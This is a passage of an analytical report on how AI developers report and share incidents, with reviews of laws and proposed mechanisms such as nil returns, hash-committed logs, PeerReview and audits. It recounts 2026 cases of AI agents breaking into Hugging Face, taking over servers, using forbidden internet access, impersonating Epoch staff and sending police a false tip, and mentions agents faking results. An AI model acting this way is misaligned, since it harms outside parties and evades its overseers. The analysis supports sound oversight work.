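"Immediately" is stricter than any of the state deadlines, but it came from a task force, not from a law that sets fines. It also leaves open when the duty to report begins. An engineer who sees an odd line in a log hasn't necessarily discovered an incident, and a company that reported every odd line would soon overwhelm whoever receives the reports. Michael's process will have to define when the duty begins and what happens to a report after it arrives. So far, the plan is for developers to send information to the government.

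The agencies' guidance goes into more detail. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments in which companies test their models. NIST, NSA and CISA devote the last three of their ten practices to reporting:

- Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties.
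- Practice 9 is to notify the government.
- Practice 10 is to share information publicly.

None of the three is specifically about telling other developers. "Affected party" more naturally describes a company whose servers S's agent entered than a rival whose models may have the same flaw. Notifying the government has the same limitation as the state laws.

Public sharing could reach every developer, including those outside the Forum. If S publishes a report on its website, A to E can all read the same text and nobody has to relay it, so publication is in effect the simplest broadcast protocol. It also exposes S the most to lawsuits, bad publicity and attackers. If publishing is voluntary, the developers that do it will probably be mainly those that expect the story to come out anyway or that value a reputation for candor.

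In an earlier practice, the agencies advise each developer to create a channel for receiving outside reports of control incidents. This fills a small gap, because without a channel, a report from A might sit for weeks in the inbox of somebody at S who doesn't know what to do with it.

Federal work on sharing incident information is still at an early stage. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, where the Frontier Model Forum presented its distinction between information sharing and incident reporting. NIST lists incident information sharing as an area for future work in its November 2 bulletin.

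Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime. He argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and that companies could have prevented them by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. If he is right, that is a reason to get reports to rivals quickly, because a rival can check its own test environment for a known misconfiguration in an afternoon, whereas a flaw in how everybody trains models might take months to fix.

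### An authority that doesn't have to relay

All the laws have the same basic form. The developer reports to an authority, and the authority has no duty to tell other developers.

Suppose S is honest and has an incident serious enough to meet New York's definition. It files a full and accurate report within 72 hours. The office must review the report and consider sending it to the attorney general. It may also send the report to other government bodies, but the other developers, A to E, don't receive it.

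If filing counts as broadcasting, validity fails, because S is a correct sender and the other correct developers will never deliver its report. If the office also counts as a party, agreement fails too, because the office has accepted the report and the five rivals never will. Yet S and the office have both done everything the law requires. The rivals learn nothing from S's prompt report, just as they learned nothing when S withheld its report, although all three guarantees held in that case.

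The failure comes from how the network is connected, because forwarding works only if the correct parties can reach one another. When six developers email one another, a report has many possible routes. If every report goes through one office, there is only one route, and the office can block a report by filing it away, even if it doesn't intend to.

The powers spelled out in California's and New York's laws probably don't allow either state's office to forward the full report to A. New York's law lets its office transmit reports to "other governmental entities". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government among the possible recipients in California. Both states also exempt the reports from public records requests, so A couldn't get S's report that way.

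Both laws keep reports secret to encourage companies to report candidly. A developer would write more guardedly if it knew that competitors and plaintiffs could read every word. But the secrecy also prevents rivals from learning what went wrong.

California's office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymized and aggregated, starting in 2027. New York's must do the same starting in 2028. New York's summary goes to the governor and senior legislators, and it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If S filed a report in New York in January 2027, the office wouldn't have to include it in a summary until a year later. A might then learn that there had been, say, three critical incidents in New York, but not which flaw to look for.

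The information could reach many more developers without S doing anything more. A developer may well have to report the same incident to authorities in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels. None of those authorities currently has a duty to relay the reports, but if any one of them did, all the developers would get them.

An authority would also have some advantages over a rival as a relay. It doesn't compete with S, so it gains nothing by keeping a warning to itself. It could remove S's name and the most dangerous details from every copy, and check the evidence before passing on a technical claim. But checking might take months, and a single office with a complete collection of AI companies' failures would attract hackers.

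The different deadlines create a minor complication. S would file in New York after three days but might not file in California until day 15, when it would know more, so the two reports would differ even though S was honest in both. Authorities comparing them could not distinguish a correction from equivocation without the kind of labeling described earlier, in which each new version refers to the one it replaces.

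New York's law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. A developer that chooses this option must send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authorities. Legislators could similarly require a copy, or at least a header, for the other developers, although this would be far more controversial.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could obtain enough information to investigate, and would have a "security-strengthening authority" to make demands of all relevant AI providers. A to E might never see S's report, but they would receive an instruction based on it. For safety, the instruction could work nearly as well as the report if it were specific, such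 as "revoke this type of credential in all test environments". It would work less well for unfamiliar flaws, where the agency wouldn't yet know what to demand and A's engineers would learn most from the raw logs.

### What GovAI recommends and what the Forum fears

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. Two would extend the duty to report to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Three concern evidence: independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Kara also wants governments to test safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Finally, he recommends that developers be required to plan how to fix their failures, that somebody follow up to make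 sure they do, and that regimes ensure the lessons reach the whole industry.

The wider reporting duty and the sharing of lessons matter most to S's rivals, who would need both. Under the wider duty alone, S would have to report its March incident, but the report would stay with the authority. Authorities required to share lessons would have few to share without the wider duty, because so few incidents cross the present thresholds. A polished summary months later could also count as "lessons", though it would be less useful than the prompt, identical report that reliable broadcast's agreement property would give every developer.

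The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad mandates. It argues that loose definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones, and would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare the results. It adds that requiring reports doesn't give a government the staff to act on them. The Forum would define reportable incidents by concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and leave near misses mainly to voluntary channels.

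Its worry about volume is reasonable. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. A small state office couldn't investigate thousands of near misses, but it wouldn't have to investigate each one to pass on a standard header. Engineers at five AI companies could probably sort through them faster than the office could. The volume is also informative, since a thousand escapes of the same type would strongly suggest an industry-wide problem.

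The complaint about vague definitions applies equally to voluntary sharing. Under the Forum's own agreement, each company decides whether an event is worth mentioning, and the public can't see how consistently companies make that decision.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. In New York, S's 72 hours to report can begin when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred. If S described such an incident to the Forum's other members, its message would be good evidence of when it knew. S's lawyers might well tell it to say nothing to them until it had filed with the state.

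At present, though, this should rarely happen, because the state thresholds are so high that almost everything members would want to share falls below them. S, for example, could describe its March incident to all five rivals without triggering either state's reporting duty. The conflict would be much more serious if governments adopted GovAI's first recommendation, because near misses are what the Forum hopes its members will discuss informally. Legislators could reduce the conflict by letting a report to the other developers, with a copy to the authority, satisfy both systems, so that S would have no reason to avoid one channel for fear of the other.

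The table compares the main arrangements from the point of view of S's rivals.

| Arrangement | Must S send a report? | By when? | To whom? | Must the recipient pass it on to other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | No | No published deadline | Other members | No published duty |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
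| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
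| White House task force | Yes, according to the task force | "Immediately" | Federal officials, under the planned process | No announced duty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | No, it is voluntary | No binding deadline | Affected parties, government and the public | No |

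## How did the AI incidents of 2026 become known?

According to GovAI, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and the AI developers themselves. The legal reporting channels played little part in making the incidents public.

Four dates help compare the cases: when the incident happened, when the responsible organization detected it, when the organization told those affected, and when somebody published an account.

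### Hugging Face spoke first

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Dubach, citing Hugging Face's timeline, notes that the company detected the intrusion itself and cut off access on July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. At that point, the company had informed law enforcement but didn't know which model the agents were using.

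On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, as any customer might. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in the company's own research systems. They saw no connection to the breach until they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favorite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking for credentials to be revoked.

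OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. Willison, who worked from a talk by OpenAI staff, puts the first contact on July 16. A Security Affairs article that quotes Reuters says they first discussed the breach on or around July 20. These dates are probably compatible if the earlier contact was only the customer's question and the later one was about who had carried out the breach.

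The case fits awkwardly with a model in which the developer is the sender. OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, but OpenAI first heard of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face. Until July 20, OpenAI had no report of the break-in to withhold, and a reporting deadline that began at discovery wouldn't have led to an earlier one.

After July 20, OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, because Hugging Face had the server address in its own records and had already gone to the authorities. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing within a day, but that is weak evidence of what a developer would do about an incident that nobody else could trace to it.

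Reporting laws did little to make the incidents known. California officials considered the break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold, and OpenAI sent its EU notice to authorities who had no duty to pass it on to other developers.

### What OpenAI had noticed before July

OpenAI released further details in stages. By July 28 it had identified four accounts at four services that were involved in the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). At the Black Hat security conference on August 5, two OpenAI employees described the events and traced them to a training run that began on May 7. The technical report followed on August 26.

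By OpenAI's own account, its staff had seen parts of the problem well before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, after another alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
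- On July 5, responders found that an internal server for software packages had been taken over at administrator level. They shut it down, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

The June decision is the clearest example of staff seeing an event and judging it minor. The May observation is harder to classify, because one team noticed something whose importance the incident response leaders did not know. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were not aware of the message board. A sharing rule based on what "the company" knows would therefore have to specify whose knowledge counts.

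On July 6, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported a vulnerability to one affected company, JFrog, which makes the package software. A fix from JFrog could protect other users of the software, but safety teams at rival developers wouldn't learn from it that models in testing had taken over a server.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The admission is useful, although a company does itself less damage by admitting it missed a warning than by admitting it hid one.

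OpenAI arranged an outside investigation, but its purpose was to study what the agents did and why, not to test this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two employees of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from July 7 or later. The events in May and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The report therefore provides good evidence about the agents' behavior but very little about when OpenAI's staff knew of it.

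OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledges that it was wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgments about drafting and redaction. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

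### The activity of May 13

OpenAI's August report briefly describes how, on May 13, an agent in a training run used a publicly exposed user credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file it needed.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher from Germany, found more in September: agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported this on September 16. Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026) adds that two outside experts, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, found his reading of the logs convincing. Von Arx, whose group looks for traces of stray AI agents, called the activity a clear warning sign.

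The fullest account of OpenAI's reply is in 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), a Chinese summary of the news reports. OpenAI's spokesperson said the August report had already disclosed the May 13 event, and that the company had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. The researchers saw signs of an attempt to map Hugging Face's network, but no evidence of a break-in. Neither they nor OpenAI found that this activity was part of the July attack.

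OpenAI may have withheld the rest of the May activity, failed to notice it or judged it minor. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks the company failed to notice it, and that noticing would have let it prevent the much larger July incident. The first claim fits OpenAI's account of missed signals. The second is harder to assess because nobody has connected the two events, though an investigation in May might still have led OpenAI to tighten its controls.

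Public evidence doesn't settle why the August report omitted the second account and the odd files. OpenAI's investigators may not have found them, or may have found them and thought a brief description of the day was enough, which is how OpenAI's reply reads. Or somebody may have left them out to make the day look less serious. It would help to know whether OpenAI notified Hugging Face before or after Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery, but 凤凰网 gives no date for the notice.

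Other cases point more clearly to poor monitoring. When agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes open-source software, OpenAI's staff did not realize their own AI was responsible until the Nightingale Collective found the activity, according to 凤凰网, which cited people familiar with the matter.

The Collective also found agents posting messages on an obscure German wiki. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes the search that followed. Agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki between May and July and left more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. A public page of website statistics at Vanderbilt University had recorded some of their queries. These traces were on other people's websites, so researchers could find them without OpenAI's cooperation.

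OpenAI drew criticism for not disclosing the wiki incident. It is unclear whether the company knew about it, and the criticism is fair only if it did or should have. By mid-September, 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about Hugging Face, a more serious legal consequence than Delangue's mild response might have suggested.

### Anthropic and the Philadelphia police

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

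According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the fake tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met them the next day. Both Anthropic and the police made the incident public on October 9. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to tell the police.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. A reporting deadline could have shortened the nine days after detection, but not the time before it. Nine days is within California's limit for critical incidents but over New York's, though a false tip falls far below either state's threshold.

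In an internal review, Anthropic found that Claude had submitted a false tip and taken other unintended actions that affected the White House and other government agencies. It described the incidents as having "minimal real-world impact" and as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents already reported. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that in a separate case the model submitted forms to a government website, which Anthropic did not name, when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic notified each agency involved, briefed the White House, and turned off Claude's internet access in internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

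The evidence supports Anthropic's account of the impact in Philadelphia. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the center that would have vetted it. But Anthropic was arguably lucky that the website caught it, and a more plausible tip might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

The police had the false tip in their records but no reason to look at it, and they would probably never have learned where it came from if Anthropic had said nothing. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore better evidence of willingness to report than OpenAI's announcement in July, when the victim already had part of the proof. However, by October researchers had spent weeks searching the web for stray agents, and Anthropic may have preferred to publish before they found one of Anthropic's.

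### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

The third case began in October, when the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave frontier AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, where they tried to access hidden data and impersonated Epoch's staff. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, and that they returned to the real one twice. Trajectory therefore apparently noticed the problem while the test was still running.

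Both organizations published accounts on the same day, November 13 according to Neely. He doesn't give the date Epoch first learned of the activity. No law required either organization to publish. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at a minimum, get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively, and report fully afterwards.

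Neely argues that the two were so open because each was certain the other would publish. This fits the earlier condition for when withholding a report is worthwhile. If Epoch is sure to publish, Trajectory's chance of detection is close to 100%, and even a modest loss from looking evasive would outweigh the benefit of silence. But Neely is inferring a motive from an outcome. He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open. An evaluation company may even win clients by examining its own mistakes in public, so it has more to gain from openness than a company selling the model that made them.

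This case also makes it harder to decide who should report. The evaluator ran the test, Epoch owned the website, and another company may have built the agents. Any of the three might know something the others don't. Sharing rules that bind only AI developers would have required nothing from the evaluator or Epoch, the two organizations that published.

### Who had evidence, and how did rivals find out?

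The table gives the dates for the main cases, with the two episodes at Hugging Face listed separately.

| Incident | Event | Detection by the responsible organization | Notice to those affected | Publication | First to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Alert on July 19, link to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
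| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face | May 13 | No date given | Private notice, no date given | August 26 in part, September 16 in more detail | OpenAI in part, then an independent researcher |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | Anthropic and the police, on the same day |
| Agents tested by Trajectory target Epoch's website | October | Apparently during the test | No date given | November 13 | Trajectory and Epoch, on the same day |

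In every case in the table, evidence existed outside the organization responsible. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, Wiedermann-Moeller had logs from May, the police had a false tip, and Epoch had a website it could examine. This evidence was more useful to some of them than to others. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it, and the tip the police received looked like ordinary spam.

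None of these accounts mentions a dedicated channel for informing other developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may have exchanged private warnings, which would not appear in public accounts. The documented sources are blog posts, a conference talk, technical reports and news stories, all available to the public.

However, the details came out slowly. Hugging Face's post on July 16 gave other developers a reason to check whether their own agents were responsible. On July 21 they learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and the technical report came 36 days later. This resembled a split report, except that OpenAI had published no cryptographic commitment and nobody had agreed on a date for the details. For several weeks, safety teams that wanted to look for the same behavior in their own models had to work from partial updates.

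### The incidents missing from the list

These cases can't be used to estimate how often developers withhold incidents, because an incident that a developer successfully withholds never gets onto a list of known incidents. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the way cases enter a sample determines what can be learned from it.

Suppose a list contains 12 incidents, all of which the developers reported promptly after detecting them. The list would be the same whether those were the only incidents or the developers had withheld another 100 that left no trace outside the companies. In the second case, they would have withheld 89% of all incidents.

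METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even a list this long is useful only as a minimum. Johnson's account suggests that the true total may be far higher, but most of the missing incidents could be ones that nobody noticed or that somebody thought trivial.

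Incidents that stay inside one company may never become public. On July 5, OpenAI discovered a takeover of one of its own servers, within a day or so of the outage that exposed it. The takeover would probably count as a control incident under the US agencies' later definition. It became public as background to the Hugging Face break-in, and outsiders might never have heard of it if the agents had gone no further. OpenAI was not necessarily hiding it, since the public announcement came about two weeks later, on July 21, and no sharing rule required a report. But nobody can say how many similar events at other companies ended before an agent reached someone else's server.

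The delays in the table are biased too, because the incidents that take longest to detect are the least likely to be on a list compiled in 2026. If another false tip from July takes a year to discover, it won't raise the average until 2027. Incidents that nobody has found yet may therefore have longer delays than Anthropic's 72 days.

The cases also don't show which developers are safer or more candid. OpenAI appears most often partly because its July break-in led researchers to look for traces of its agents. The accounts above include no agents attributed to Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft. Those companies' agents may have behaved better, or their monitoring may have missed more. The researchers who searched the web in September were also mostly not looking for those companies' agents.

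## How could a withheld report be detected?

When S hides its March incident, its rivals have no message to examine. They could change this by requiring every developer to send a message on a fixed date, whether or not it has had an incident.

### Nil returns

A nil return is a signed statement, due on a fixed date, that a developer had nothing to report for the period. Suppose the six developers' returns are due on the first of every month. On April 1, S must send either a report of its March incident or a nil return.

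Terminating reliable broadcast requires developers to know when a message is due, and the fixed date tells them. If the developers run the three-day Dolev-Strong protocol for each return, a developer that has recorded nothing from S by the end of April 3 delivers SF ("sender faulty"). *Terminating Reliable Broadcast* uses the same idea to detect crashes. Every process keeps broadcasting numbered messages, and if a process delivers the special "nothing came" value instead of a message, it suspects the sender.

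Somebody at S therefore has to sign a false statement to hide an incident, whereas before S could simply do nothing. A manager who would let a draft report sit with the lawyers for months might refuse to sign one. If the incident is discovered later, S also can't claim that it was still investigating, because it told everyone there was nothing to report.

S could still claim that it hadn't noticed the incident or had thought it minor. The second claim would be harder to make on a more detailed form, such as one with separate counts of reportable incidents, events still under investigation, and events that staff had classed as minor.

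| What happened at S in March | Truthful return |
|---|---|
| No incident | Three zeros |
| Incident not noticed | Three zeros |
| Incident judged below the threshold | One minor event |
| Slow report | One event under investigation |
| Withheld report | One reportable incident |

A dishonest S might well enter its incident as one minor event, since a dishonest judgment is hard to prove. But the rivals would still learn from that answer that there was something to ask about.

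If S enters three zeros instead, the false return passes every check in the protocol. The correct developers all deliver the same signed text, once and on time, so validity, agreement, integrity and termination hold. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes the same loophole in a storage system whose users declare how much space they will contribute. If zero is a valid setting, a fault detector can't expose a freeloader who chooses it. The paper proposes a minimum contribution, but requiring a minimum number of incidents would push honest developers to invent some.

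### Comparing zeros with an expected rate

Polio surveillance has a better way to check whether a report of zero cases is credible. Health workers look for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs that polio and other illnesses can cause. *Surveillance Indicators*, from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), calls for at least 80% of expected weekly or monthly reports to arrive on time, including reports of zero cases. GPEI also expects health workers to find at least one case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15. A region with two million children under 15 should therefore find at least 20 cases a year. If it reports none, probably nobody is looking properly.

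Developers could apply the same test to near misses. If five companies each reported dozens in a quarter and S reported none while running just as many agents, S's rivals would have good reason to ask how it monitors its agents. However, nobody yet knows the normal rate of near misses. A careful AI developer may also have fewer of them, whereas non-polio paralysis occurs however good a country's vaccination program is. And S could report a normal number of trivial events while leaving out the serious one.

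Investigators can also compare returns with records kept for other purposes. *Analysis of a Sabin-Strain Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine Response* describes how Chinese health authorities introduced zero-case reporting in part of Sichuan province in June 2019. They also searched 31.6 million medical records at 778 institutions for symptoms such as paralysis and limping. The search found 289 people with acute flaccid paralysis since May 2016, 10 of whom were missing from the surveillance system. Experts concluded that none of the 10 had polio. The result shows that a search of source records can find missing cases, but not how often zero reports are false, because most of the search period came before zero-case reporting began.

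AI companies have source records too, such as agent transcripts, monitoring alerts and network logs. But outsiders can't search them, and a company that wants to hide an incident could alter or delete them.

### Committed logs

S can make later deletions visible by keeping a numbered log of events and publishing a hash of each entry. It computes each hash from the entry's text and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes every hash after it.

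Suppose that S's log has 20 entries on March 31 and S publishes all 20 hashes. Entry 17 describes the agent that took credentials. In June, S decides to get rid of this entry before an auditor reads the log. It has three options:

- If S deletes entry 17, the log jumps from 16 to 18 and the auditor sees the gap.
- If S deletes entry 17 and renumbers the rest, the log has only 19 entries, but S published 20 hashes.
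- If S rewrites entry 17 to describe a harmless event, hashes 17 to 20 no longer match the published ones.

S's rivals see only the hashes, so they learn how many events S logged but not what happened. They also can't see the gap after S deletes entry 17, because the published list still has 20 hashes. Somebody must therefore have the right to ask for that entry.

If S never logs an event, the entry numbers will show no gap, because entry 17 would describe the next event instead. S could also describe the March incident vaguely, for example as "agent error in test, fixed", so that an auditor would pass over it.

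Both tricks are easier if a person writes the entries after the company has decided what to admit. Suppose instead that S's monitoring software adds every alert to the log and publishes the latest hash every hour. S would then have at most an hour to remove an alert, probably before its executives or lawyers had heard of it. The alert that OpenAI's responders investigated on June 27, 2026 would have gone into such a log whether or not staff thought it was serious. S could still switch off the monitoring before a risky test, and the log would omit any incidents the monitoring missed.

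### PeerReview

A committed log shows whether S has changed its own records. PeerReview also checks those records against what other parties sent and received. Haeberlen and colleagues tested a working version on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a system for distributing data to many recipients. *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by the same three researchers, gives business competitors as an example of parties that may be reluctant to cooperate and share information.

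Each party has witnesses, which are other parties with the job of checking it. PeerReview works as follows:

1. A party that sends a message records it in its log and attaches a signed hash of the log so far.
2. The recipient records the message in its own log and returns a signed acknowledgment with its own latest hash.
3. Each party passes the signed hashes it receives to the witnesses of the party that signed them.
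4. The witnesses ask for the log and check that it forms a single chain containing all those hashes. A party that kept one log for A and another for B would fail this check.
5. The witnesses run a copy of the software that the party is supposed to use, feed it the recorded inputs, and compare its outputs with those in the log.
6. The other parties collect the witnesses' evidence and check it for themselves.

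A party is "exposed" if somebody has proof that it broke the rules, and "suspected" if it fails to answer a request or acknowledge a message. A suspected party can clear itself by responding, which is consistent with the theorem that observers can suspect an omission but can't prove it without a time limit. The guarantees hold only if a developer or at least one of its witnesses is correct, so if three of the six developers might be faulty, each needs three witnesses.

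PeerReview would work well against a developer that suppresses somebody else's report. Suppose S is honest and sends its report to A, but A breaks the rules by not relaying it to the other four. If A signs an acknowledgment, S passes it to A's witnesses. If A then leaves the report out of its log, the log contradicts A's signature. If A includes it, the witnesses' copy of the software produces four outgoing messages that A's log lacks. If A refuses to sign an acknowledgment, every correct developer eventually suspects it.

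This method would not work if S hid its own incident. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify whether a party correctly reports what it observes in the outside world. For example, a faulty weather station could report a light breeze as a heavy gale, and detecting the error would require data from nearby stations or a satellite image. Similarly, S's rivals would need independent evidence to detect an incident inside S that it did not report.

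Two dishonest developers can also protect each other. If S tells A about the incident in confidence and neither logs the conversation, the witnesses won't know it took place. The software comparison also requires that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so witnesses could use it to check a rule such as "relay every report within 24 hours", but not whether S's staff were right to call an event minor.

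The witnesses in this example are S's competitors, and S would not want them to read its logs. PeerReview can substitute a hash for any part of a message that the software never examines, so A could check that S had relayed a report without A seeing the technical details. Competitors may also neglect checks that take work and don't benefit them. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) studies how to keep participants accountable when they are selfish.

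S could also wait until the evidence has been deleted. Haeberlen and colleagues let parties delete old log entries to save space, but warn that a fault may go undetected if evidence of it surfaces only afterward. They recommend keeping entries for months at least. Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so AI developers should probably keep theirs for years. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve, which would make deleting that data a violation in itself.

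### Certificate Transparency and the power to refuse

Under Certificate Transparency, companies log website certificates that they could otherwise hide, because browsers reject unlogged ones. Websites use these certificates, issued by companies called certificate authorities, to prove their identity to browsers. If an authority mistakenly gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the criminal can impersonate the bank, and the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any that use its name.

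When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed receipt, which browsers then look for. According to *Certificate Transparency*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning if a certificate comes without a receipt.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* doesn't treat a certificate as improperly issued just because it lacks the required receipts, but Chrome won't accept it. This gives authorities a strong reason to log certificates even without a rule that they must. Encryption Consulting, a security company, reports that since June 2026 a separate Chrome policy has required authorities to log certificates before issuing them.

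In March 2023, Safari and Chrome rejected more than 150,000 certificates that authorities had issued with invalid receipts, according to SSLMate, a certificate company. But *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) notes that Chrome enforces its rules only for certificates that trace back to authorities it trusts by default. An organization that runs a private authority for its own computers can therefore leave its certificates out of the logs.

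A fake certificate is useless to a criminal until it is shown to a browser, which can then demand a receipt. Incident reports have no similar point at which someone can refuse them, because S benefits from keeping the incident hidden and never has to show it to anyone.

Other organizations could refuse S something it wants. Large customers might buy models only from developers with up-to-date nil returns, or governments might require the returns before a model is released. Either rule would put pressure on a developer that had sent nothing, but S could satisfy it with a false return. Rivals could also stop sending S their own reports, but then S's models would keep flaws that the rivals already knew about.

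Applying the refusal to computing power might work better. Suppose a cloud provider refused to start a large training run or evaluation until S had entered it in a committed log. S would then have to log the run before anything could go wrong in it. When the run ended, the rules would require S to add a second entry stating whether any agent had overstepped. S could still lie in the second entry, but a missing entry would be obvious, and an auditor would have a complete list of runs to choose from.

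No such arrangement exists among AI developers. One weakness would be that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power but also develop AI models, so they would be refusing service to competitors and enforcing the rule on themselves.

### Auditing a sample

Suppose that S's committed log contains 200 events, all classed as minor, and that S has wrongly classed five of them. An auditor doesn't have time to investigate all 200, so she picks 40 at random. She misses all five only if they are all among the 160 events that she doesn't examine. Her chance of finding at least one is

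1 − (160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.68.

Sampling 80 events raises the chance to about 92%. But if S has misclassified only one event, a sample of 40 has just a 20% chance of including it. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting repeated suppression than a single suppressed incident, however serious it is.

The auditor has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five misclassified events in a sample of 40 if she recognizes every one she sees. If she recognizes each one only half the time, her chance falls to about 41%. She could improve her chances by concentrating on suspicious events, such as those that S downgraded in severity after its lawyers became involved.

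To get even these results, she needs considerable access:

- S must give her the complete list of events, which she can check against the published hashes.
- She, not S, must choose the sample. She could use random numbers drawn publicly after S has published its hashes, so that S can't predict which events she will examine.
- For each chosen event, she needs the agent's transcripts, the original alerts and the network logs, because S's own summary might repeat the misclassification.
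- She must be able to question the staff who classified the event.

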